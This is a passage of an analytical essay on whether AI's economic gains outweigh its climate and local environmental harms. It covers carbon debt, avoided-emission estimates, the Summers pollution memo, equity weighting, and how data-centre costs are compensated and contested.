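Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, used the climate simulator En-ROADS to separate AI's own emissions from those of the growth it causes. AI's own emissions add about 0.1 degrees of warming by 2100. If AI eventually makes world output 25 per cent larger, expected warming rises from 3.3 to 3.6 degrees. The harm is in degrees and the gain is in output, so one cannot be subtracted directly from the other, but the results show that growth could matter about three times as much for the climate as the data centres do.

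*Will AI derail global climate goals?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports that cutting the energy AI needs by three-quarters makes a negligible difference to warming in 2100 without new climate policy. Even if people didn't use AI more as it became cheaper, which in practice they do, the cut could prevent only about three-quarters of that 0.1 degrees. Sterman also tested a scenario in which AI halves the cost of new nuclear power stations. Walsh reports in *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?* that these stations replaced some coal and gas but also displaced wind and solar farms that companies would otherwise have built, so the climate benefit was very small.

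Timing is a further problem, because data centres emit now, while an AI-designed battery or cement might take decades to get from the laboratory into enough factories to matter. Sterman and Turliuk call the emissions in between a carbon debt. Suppose AI adds 100 million tonnes a year for ten years and then saves 100 million a year for the next ten. After 20 years AI has added nothing to the total, but the planet has been warmer in the meantime. Ice that melted in those years doesn't refreeze when later savings cancel the emissions, and forests that burned don't reappear. They conclude that the extra warming and damage can persist for decades to millennia, and that "carbon neutrality does not imply climate neutrality". Their case is strongest for damage that can't be undone, like a higher sea level, because temperature itself roughly follows the total amount of carbon dioxide emitted.

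The carbon debt from computing alone looks modest. A study described in Carbon Pulse's *Rapid AI rollout could add nearly 3 bln tonnes of CO2* (2026) estimates that AI could add almost 3 billion tonnes before the emissions it saves outweigh those it causes. That is about a month of world emissions and would warm the planet by a little over a thousandth of a degree, though at $190 a tonne it would cause about $570 billion of damage. *Why the Timing of AI Deployment Matters for the Carbon Budget*, a commentary by researchers who also wrote a paper on AI and carbon budgets, argues for building clean power faster rather than for stopping AI. The 3 billion tonnes cover only the AI sector's own footprint, and the debt from AI-driven growth would be far larger.

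### Emissions that AI could avoid

The case that AI will help the climate rests on cutting emissions elsewhere in the economy. The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that wide use of existing AI applications could avoid 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. That is four times data centres' expected emissions that year, or three times if data centres grow unusually fast. The savings come from many small improvements. For example, AI can help cement makers choose fuel, drivers plan routes, and building managers cut the energy used for heating and cooling by about a tenth.

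This estimate depends on wide adoption, but the agency sees no momentum towards it because companies lack data, skills and digital equipment, and says the effect could be marginal. Rebound could also cancel the savings, for example if people leave buses and trains for driverless cars. In a newer analysis, the agency estimates possible energy savings of 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3 per cent of the energy the world's consumers use. It also expects AI-driven growth to raise energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent, so total energy use might not fall even if companies adopted every one of these applications.

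The savings are larger in *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025), which estimates that AI could avoid 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions a year by 2035 in only three sectors, while data centres add 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes.

| Sector | Avoided in 2035 (billion tonnes a year) | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.8 | AI raises the output of solar and wind farms by up to 20% |
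| Meat and dairy | 0.9 to 3.0 | AI makes meat and milk substitutes better and cheaper, and their market share rises from about 8–14% to 18–50% |
| Cars | 0.5 to 0.6 | More people share vehicles and buy electric ones |

All of these conditions are demanding. Better forecasts mostly help grids accept power that they would otherwise turn away, which in most countries is well under 20 per cent of wind and solar output. The highest figure for meat and dairy depends on substitutes matching the price of every traditional product and taking up to half the market within about a decade.

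The conclusion holds without meat and dairy, with savings of 2.3 to 2.4 billion tonnes, still more than the highest estimate for data centres. It may not hold without electricity, because the savings are then 1.4 to 3.6 billion tonnes, and the low end is less than data centres might add. The researchers also leave out rebound effects and the use of AI in polluting industries, although oil and gas companies already use it to find and produce fuel more cheaply. The savings are what AI could achieve if governments and companies directed it at the climate. Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026), a campaign group, calls the evidence for massive climate benefits "weak", which is fair for what AI has achieved so far.

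In Ye's model, AI would have to cut the carbon intensity of the world economy by around 28 per cent in the internet-like future, and by 90 per cent in the industrial-revolution one, for its savings to cancel its emissions without stronger climate policy. The smaller cut is like moving from Cambodia's carbon intensity to Greece's. AI might contribute part of such a cut, but no model here gives a good reason to expect all of it.

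The comparison also depends on which kind of AI produces the savings. Programs that tune a building's heating or forecast wind power need little computing, and most of it could be done without the huge data centres that firms are building for chatbots and software agents. The savings are a good reason to use these programs, but a much weaker reason to accept the emissions of a new data centre that customers use mostly for other things.

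### The argument for a net gain

The economic case that automation is worth its environmental cost needs four premises:

- The models put a price on all the important harms.
- The productivity gains are real.
- The gains continue for as long as the harms do.
- One sum can stand for everyone affected.

No model prices all the harms, but if the counted damage is 2.4 per cent of the gain, as Muller estimates, the uncounted damage to water, wildlife and health would have to be about 40 times the counted damage to cancel the gain. With 40 per cent of existing and planned data centres assigned to AI, it would have to be seven or eight times the counted damage. But at $1,200 a tonne of carbon, uncounted damage equal to about 60 per cent of the counted damage would be enough. The price of carbon therefore affects the net gain more than most of the missing items do, unless someone finds a defensible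 way to value an extinct species or a child's lead poisoning, which could change the result at any carbon price.

The models assume the gains, so they can't show that the gains are real. Muller tries several figures for the rise in GDP, and Ye's team chooses growth paths by analogy with earlier technologies. Evidence for the gains has to come from studies of workers and firms, which find smaller gains across whole firms than in controlled tests. A gain of a few tenths of a per cent of GDP seems likely enough, and it would be sufficient for the argument except at the highest carbon prices.

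The models give the least reassurance about how long the gains will last. A server is obsolete in about five years, but the carbon dioxide from running it warms the planet for centuries. Later gains will help to offset that damage if AI keeps raising output, but if the boom ends and firms abandon half-used data centres, the gains will stop while the damage continues. Ye's team assumes that faster growth lasts until 2100, so its results can't show what would happen if that growth ended sooner.

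These models assume, without justifying it, that one sum can stand for everyone. DICE treats humanity as a single consumer, and Ye's team deliberately leaves out the distribution of income. In such a model, a profitable year in California can offset a flooded field in Bangladesh. Muller's ratio likewise sets harm in other countries against American gains. Greenhouse gases cause about $3 billion of the $3.7 billion in harm that he attributes to AI. If that harm is spread as the damage from American emissions has been so far, about $2.1 billion of it falls on people outside the United States, while the $154 billion in output he compares it with is all American.

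## From a net gain to a fair one: compensation in theory and on record

If AI adds $154 billion a year to American output and its data centres do $3.7 billion of damage, the people who gain could pay for all the damage and still keep more than $150 billion. Many economists would count that as an improvement even if nobody pays, because under the potential compensation test a change is a gain if the winners could compensate the losers.

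### Winners who could pay

Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, two economists working in Britain, proposed the compensation test in 1939. Kaldor's paper, which Hausman reprints in *Philosophy of Economics*, uses the repeal of the Corn Laws, the British tariffs on imported grain, as its example. Repeal made bread cheaper and cost landlords some of their rent. Because the government could have taxed the gainers, repaid the landlords and left everyone else better off, Kaldor counted repeal as a gain. He thought politicians should decide whether to repay the landlords.

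The stricter standard, named after Vilfredo Pareto, requires that a change make someone better off and nobody worse off. Hausman and McPherson (1998) describe an arrangement as efficient in this sense when nobody can get more of what they prefer without someone else getting less. Hardly any power station meets the Pareto standard, because somebody downwind loses at least a little. The firm could meet it by paying the people it harms. The two standards differ only in whether the firm must make that payment.

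The potential compensation test also gives less weight to poor people's losses. Suppose a mine would earn a company $1,000 for each family in a village but dry up the village well. A family with few savings could pay at most $50 to keep the mine away, but would not give up the well for less than $5,000. The mine fails Kaldor's version of the test, because the company can't afford to pay each family $5,000. Hicks suggested checking instead whether the losers could bribe the winners to give up the change. The families can't, so the mine passes his version. The result depends on whether the test treats the villagers as owning the water.

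### The 1991 World Bank memo

*The Lawrence Summers Memo* (Summers, 1991) took this reasoning to its limit. The memo, signed by Lawrence Summers when he was chief economist of the World Bank, asked whether the bank should encourage dirty industries to move to poor countries. It called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable". After the memo leaked, a Brazilian minister described the argument as "perfectly logical but totally insane", according to The Nation's *Larry Summers's Ghosts*.

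Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001) reports that Lant Pritchett, a junior colleague of Summers, drafted the memo as seven pages of comments on a bank report about trade. Pritchett says that the pollution passage was an ironic aside and that somebody took it out of context before leaking it. In 1992, however, Summers told The Harvard Crimson that he had written the memo himself, using irony, and that he did not favour valuing a life by what a person will earn. He later called its basic sentiment "obviously all wrong". The memo's argument still deserves an answer, because Johnson's *Potential gains from trade in dirty industries* defends it in earnest and parts of it survive in ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

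One of the memo's three reasons is that the cost of harmful pollution depends on the earnings people lose to illness and death, so the cost is lowest where wages are lowest. If pollution costs a worker ten years of earnings, the loss is $500,000 at $50,000 a year and $10,000 at $1,000 a year. Moving the pollution from the richer country to the poorer one would appear to save the world $490,000. One objection is that lost earnings are a bad measure of a lost life, since they assign no value to the life of a pensioner.

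Johnson replies that poor people themselves make such trades. Someone close to starving may take a better-paid job that endangers their health, and an outsider who forbids it makes them poorer. This is a fair defence when the worker understands the danger and gets the wage, but it doesn't cover a neighbour who breathes the same air and gets nothing. The price people accept is also not always a good guide to their welfare. Hausman and McPherson (2009) point out in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that people with false beliefs can prefer what is worse for them. Most economists now value deaths by willingness to pay instead of lost earnings, but when they scale it to national income, they still assign a lower value to a death in a poorer country.

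The memo also argued that the first units of pollution do little harm, so thinly populated African countries are "vastly UNDER-polluted". Fewer people do breathe the smoke in an empty place. But in Muller's formula, an extra microgram of fine particles kills the same share of people however clean the air was before. The curves used by the Global Burden of Disease project, a large international study of causes of death, are steeper in clean air than in very dirty air, the reverse of what the memo assumes. Dirty work also tends to go where there are workers, as it did in Guiyu and Kolwezi.

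The memo's remaining reason was that people want a clean environment more as they get richer. Its example is a small risk of prostate cancer, which matters less in a country where many children die before they are five. Johnson adds that cancer caused 6 per cent of American deaths in 1900 and nearly 30 per cent in 2000, as other causes receded. Yet by Johnson's own figures, life expectancy in developing countries had reached 63 by 2000, which is long enough to get cancer. Many of the poisons also harm people long before old age, and in Guiyu the lead was in the blood of children under six. Poor families have less money to pay for clean air, but that doesn't mean they care less about it. The economist Joan Martínez-Alier summed up the memo's principle as "the poor sell cheap", according to *Lawrence Summers’ Principle* (2013).

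Even if all three reasons were sound, they would show only that a bargain exists, not that the people harmed would agree to it or be paid. In *Noxious Markets*, the philosopher Debra Satz argues that a poor country might refuse the bargain, or hold out for better terms, if it were not so poor. Its government may also be corrupt and keep the money while the waste goes to the poorest citizens. *Ethics in Welfare Economics* (Hausman and McPherson, 2006) uses the memo as an example of how moral assumptions enter economics unnoticed. Satz credits Hausman and McPherson with observing that the memo treats each nation as one person, so a village's loss disappears in the nation's gain.

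Payments to a whole community do not fully solve this. Supporters of a market in hazards say a town could spend the money on better schools and hospitals, but College of Charleston's *Wenz on Free Market and Cost-Benefit approach to distribution of env. hazards* argues that a child dying of cancer gets little benefit from a new swimming pool.

A different objection comes from within economics. Where nobody clearly owns a river, a factory can pollute it without paying, so the country's dirty goods look cheap and it seems to have a natural advantage in making them. Crikey, an Australian news site, credits Graciela Chichilnisky with showing this in 1994. Part of the apparent gain from trade is then damage that the polluter hasn't paid for. This is the most damaging objection to the memo because it shows that the trade may fail even at the memo's own aim of making the world richer.

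The memo ends with the claim that critics could use the same moral arguments against every World Bank proposal to free trade. That is partly right, since people who sew shirts for export are also poor and also sell their labor cheaply. Satz's answer is that markets differ by degree. She objects most to markets that threaten people's basic health or livelihood and in which the people affected have little information or say. By those criteria, sewing shirts in a factory with decent safety standards can be acceptable, but melting circuit boards over an open fire can't.

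Governments rejected the memo's argument. In 1994 the parties to the Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste, decided to ban exports of such waste from rich countries to poor ones. Johnson notes that the ban does not stop dirty factories from moving to poor countries, which has much the same effect as exporting the waste.

### What a dollar is worth to the person who loses it

Equity weighting means counting a dollar lost by a poor person as a larger harm than a dollar lost by a rich one. The usual formula is

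weight = (reference income ÷ income of the person who loses)^η

where η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If η is 0, every dollar counts the same. If η is 1, a dollar counts twice as much to someone with half the income, so that losing 1 per cent of income is equally bad for everyone. The British Treasury's guidance uses 1.3.

The losses that American emissions caused between 1990 and 2020 show how much this matters. The table takes these losses from Down To Earth's *US emissions caused over $10tn in global economic damage since 1990* and weights them using η = 1 and American income as the reference. The incomes are rounded averages for the same 30 years, in 2015 dollars at market exchange rates.

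| | Loss ($ billion) | Average income ($ per person) | Weight | Weighted loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,970 | 50,000 | 1 | 2,970 |
| European Union | 1,390 | 27,000 | 1.9 | 2,600 |
| India | 500 | 1,000 | 50 | 25,000 |
| Brazil | 330 | 7,500 | 6.7 | 2,200 |

India moves from third place to first, with a weighted loss more than eight times the American one. India's $500 billion loss equaled a year's income for 500 million average Indians, while America's $2.97 trillion equaled a year's income for about 59 million average Americans.

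The reversal doesn't depend on a high η. India's loss exceeds America's once a dollar lost in India counts about six times as much as one lost in America, which requires an η of only 0.46. Adjusting for India's lower prices narrows the income gap to about 14 to 1, but India's weighted loss is then $7 trillion, still more than twice America's.

Weighting also makes AI's harm look larger, but not large enough to cancel its gains. If India bears the same share of the damage from AI's greenhouse gases as it has borne from American emissions in general, its part of Muller's $3.7 billion is about $150 million. A weight of 50 raises that to more than $7 billion, which is twice the unweighted total but only about 5 per cent of the $154 billion gain.

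Many economists distrust such weights because they would justify very wasteful policies. A scheme that took $100 from Americans and delivered $3 to Indians, losing the other $97 on the way, would count as a gain of $50. These economists would rather choose the policy that produces the most output and then help poor people with cash. That argument works only if the cash arrives; otherwise, using unweighted totals treats the losers as less important. Weights are therefore more useful for showing who is hurt most than for deciding how much to spend.

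American analysts implicitly use a weight of this kind when they value every American death equally, even though poor Americans can pay much less for safety than rich ones. Few of them apply the same value to deaths in other countries.

### Replacing an aquifer or a species

Compensation works only if money can make up for the loss. Economists who favour weak sustainability think it usually can. On this view, a generation may use up oil, forests or groundwater as long as it leaves behind machines, schools and savings of at least equal value. The economist John Hartwick turned this idea into the rule that a country should invest all the profit from a resource it is using up. Norway has done something close to this with its oil.

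Supporters of strong sustainability think that some parts of nature have no substitute and that each generation should keep them intact. The ecological economist Herman Daly's example was fishing boats, which are worthless without fish. Nauru, a small Pacific island, shows how weak sustainability can fail in practice. It stripped most of its land to sell phosphate and put part of the money in a trust fund, which bad investments and spending then used up.

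An aquifer falls between the two positions because its water can be replaced in some places but may not be replaceable in others. In a wet region, a new pipe can replace it at a known price. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* describes an Indiana project that will add 25 million gallons a day for $560 million, or about $22 million for each million gallons of daily supply. But finding a new source and bringing it into service can take 20 years or more, and a dry region may have no source to find, so water pumped from under a Chilean salt flat has no such price.

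Economists can ask people how much they would pay to keep a species from going extinct. A defence of environmental economics in Resources, a magazine on environmental policy, counts the ability to include nature in such calculations as a real advance. It was answering the philosopher Mark Sagoff, who argues that satisfying people's preferences is different from improving their lives. The calculations are useful for a wetland with many similar ones nearby. But if mining destroys a plant that grows on only one hillside in New Caledonia, no payment can bring it back, and the amount people would have paid to keep it reflects only their preferences. Strong sustainability is the better guide there, and in practice it means banning mining on the hillside rather than requiring payment.

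Carbon dioxide emissions can be partly undone, since machines can in principle take the gas back out of the air. But Stanford reports that if a tonne stays in the air for 25 years before somebody removes it, half of its expected damage has already happened.

### Polluter or beneficiary

There are two competing rules for who should pay for environmental harm. Under the polluter-pays rule, which the OECD, a group of rich countries, adopted in 1972, whoever causes the harm covers its cost. Solomon Hsiang, one of the researchers who estimated the damage from American emissions, compares it with household rubbish. People pay to have their rubbish taken away, but they have never paid for their carbon, and the bill has been "accruing interest". The rule also gives polluters a reason to pollute less.

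The polluter-pays rule becomes harder to apply when the polluter is dead, bankrupt or one of many. Much of the carbon in the air came from mills and railways whose owners died long ago and did not know it did harm. Under the beneficiary-pays rule, people who are better off because of the pollution owe something even if they did not cause it. The heirs of Victorian industry are richer because of that pollution, so they would contribute.

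The polluter-pays and beneficiary-pays rules can charge different countries. If a server hall in Virginia does an accountant's work in Madrid, the polluter is in Virginia and much of the benefit is in Spain. The beneficiary-pays rule would also charge the Indian farmers who received AI monsoon forecasts, which few people would want. A sensible version would exempt anyone too poor to pay. In practice, a polluter that can raise its prices passes the cost to its customers, who are also beneficiaries, so for new pollution the two rules charge some of the same people.

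A charge on the polluter is also easier to collect. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments could tax data centres' electricity or water, which utilities already meter, and use the money to lower bills or improve the grid for the people affected. Taxing the electricity firms use encourages efficiency, while taxing the capacity they reserve discourages them from asking for more than they need. Firms may move to wherever the tax is lowest.

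Adler (2009), in *Taking Property Rights Seriously*, reaches a similar conclusion from a free-market position. He argues that people who believe in property rights can't excuse flooding someone's land by saying that the world as a whole comes out ahead, any more than they would let a developer seize a house because he could make better use of it. He is answering some defenders of markets who oppose climate policy because it might cost more than it saves. His is a strong argument against relying on potential compensation, and it doesn't depend on sympathy for the poor.

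### Payments for pipes and power

American technology companies pay for some of the costs they impose, mostly by funding water infrastructure. State laws often require large users to pay their "pro rata" share of new capacity. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* reports that one company has committed up to $400 million to public water systems around its new data centres in Louisiana. In Wisconsin, a developer's request for 1.2 million gallons a day led to upgrades that cost the developer more than $100 million. Without the upgrades, the request would have used most of the town's spare capacity, which was less than 2 million gallons a day.

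These sums are large for a town but small for the industry. The same researchers value the new water capacity that American data centres will need by 2030 at $7 billion to $58 billion, if their water use per unit of computing stays the same. According to the Water Foundation, technology companies will spend about $700 billion on American data centres in 2026. The top estimate is about 8 per cent of that year's spending, so cost is a weak reason for leaving towns to pay.

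Paying for a pipe is also not quite compensation, because the company needs the capacity itself and the payment only stops its neighbours from becoming worse off in one respect. It does nothing for a family whose well has silted up, or for people downwind of the power station. A pipe can't always secure the water either. Officials in one Virginia county recorded that raising a data centre's supply from 2 to 8 million gallons a day would limit what was left for other places and "impair" their development. In Indiana, the state is paying part of the cost of the water project that will supply Meta's campus. The project costs more than $1 billion, including wastewater treatment.

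Public money often flows the other way, to the companies. Virginia's legislative auditors found that the state's sales tax exemption for data centres was worth $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, more than twice the one-off Louisiana commitment. A tax break can pay for itself if the company would otherwise have built elsewhere, and the auditors credited the industry with tens of thousands of jobs. But a state that gives up tax to attract a polluter in effect reverses the polluter-pays rule. Some states are now changing their approach. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, and Ohio and Utah have limited their incentives or attached conditions, as Faivre and Cen report.

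Electricity bills have drawn the most political attention. According to Watten and colleagues, seven large technology companies have signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the White House issued in March 2026. It aims to keep the cost of supplying data centres off other customers' bills. Some states have firmer rules. Ohio requires large data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years. A site that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 therefore pays for 85, which leaves other customers less exposed if the boom ends. A Florida law signed in May requires regulators to make data centres pay for their own connections.

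Whether households need the protection depends on the period. Juriga and Ray (2026), in *Construction of data centers booms, as does opposition*, compared states where data centres of 100 megawatts or more had opened with states that had none. They found no sign that households were paying systematically higher rates, and most of the recent rise in bills matched general inflation. This agrees with Watten's finding for the years up to 2024.

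The next few years look worse. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states in and around the Mid-Atlantic, buys capacity years ahead by auction. Its independent monitor estimated that $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion spent in the July 2026 auction was for power that data centres need. That is $94 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, though businesses will pay some of it. The auction came four months after the pledge, so it will be a fair test of whether the signatories cover the $6.3 billion when the bills arrive.

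### Funds for harm across borders

A household in Ohio can complain to a regulator about its bill, but a farmer in India who loses income because of American carbon emissions has no such office. The closest equivalent is the United Nations fund for loss and damage, which governments agreed to create in 2022 for harm that poor countries can no longer prevent or adapt to. By late 2025 governments had pledged a little under $800 million and paid in roughly half of it.

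By 2020, US emissions since 1990 had caused about $7.2 trillion of damage in other countries. Pledges from all countries to the UN loss and damage fund total about $800 million, or 11 cents for every $1,000 of that damage. The United States pledged $17.5 million and left the fund's board in March 2025. At $190 per tonne of carbon dioxide, one year of emissions from the world's data centres causes $36 billion of damage, about 45 times the total pledged.

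The fund was not meant to settle a debt. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they also agreed that its article on loss and damage gave no basis for liability or compensation. Nature Asia's *The costs of climate change* (2026) reports that Burke and his co-authors likewise say their totals do not necessarily show what emitters owe, since compensation is a moral and legal question. Even so, one can find a payment of a hundredth of a per cent hard to describe as a response to the harm.

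In 2024, governments agreed on the Cali Fund for wildlife, which follows the beneficiary-pays rule. Companies that profit from digital records of genes, such as the DNA data used to develop drugs, are invited to pay 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue. A firm with $1 billion in revenue and $100 million in profit would pay $1 million under either formula. At least half of the money should go to needs that indigenous peoples and local communities identify. LSE names Google DeepMind, whose AlphaFold system predicts the shapes of proteins, as a company that could contribute.

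Payment into the fund is voluntary, and as of early August 2025 nobody had paid anything. Even full payment would cover little of what is needed. The seven largest American technology companies take in about $2 trillion a year, so 0.1 per cent of their revenue would be $2 billion, while LSE cites an estimate that the world will need to spend $737 billion a year on nature by 2050. The fund also charges for the use of genetic data, not for damage, so a company that cleared a forest for a mine would owe it nothing for doing so.

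### Polls, bans and consent

People near a proposed data centre can at least refuse, and many do. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey in June 2026, 21 per cent of Americans supported building new data centres in the United States, and 14 per cent would support one in their own community. Watten and colleagues cite a survey in which roughly 70 per cent opposed data centres near them. The figures are compatible because some people are unsure.

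Such polls are limited as evidence about fairness because their questions about support for a data centre "in your community" leave out what the community would get. Somebody who says no might accept a data centre that came with lower electricity bills, a new treatment plant and a binding limit on water use. The answers are good evidence that most people don't want a data centre on the terms they expect, but only weak evidence that they would refuse any terms. The gap between 21 and 14 per cent is fairly small, so unwillingness to live near something useful explains only part of the opposition.

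Refusals have stopped or delayed some data centres. Developers gave up on the Prince William Digital Gateway, a plan for up to 37 data centres beside a Civil War battlefield in Virginia, after residents sued and the courts threw out the county's rezoning. Water Foundation counts moratoria in dozens of cities and counties by early 2026. In July New York's governor paused state permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more, the first statewide moratorium. Similar bills failed in New Hampshire and Wisconsin.

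Consent requires information, which companies often withhold. Florida's law makes data centres pay for their connections but also lets state agencies sign agreements that keep a project secret for up to a year. By the time the secrecy ends, a town may have little left to decide. Satz (2023) lists a lack of relevant information and very unequal power between the two sides among the marks of a bad market.

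A ban also protects only the place that passes it. If a rich county refuses, the developer may go to a poorer one that feels it can't refuse. Maine shows how hard it is to tell willing consent from consent given out of need. The legislature voted to halt data centres above 20 megawatts until late 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill because it had no exception for a project in the town of Jay, where the paper mill had closed in 2023 and residents overwhelmingly wanted the project.
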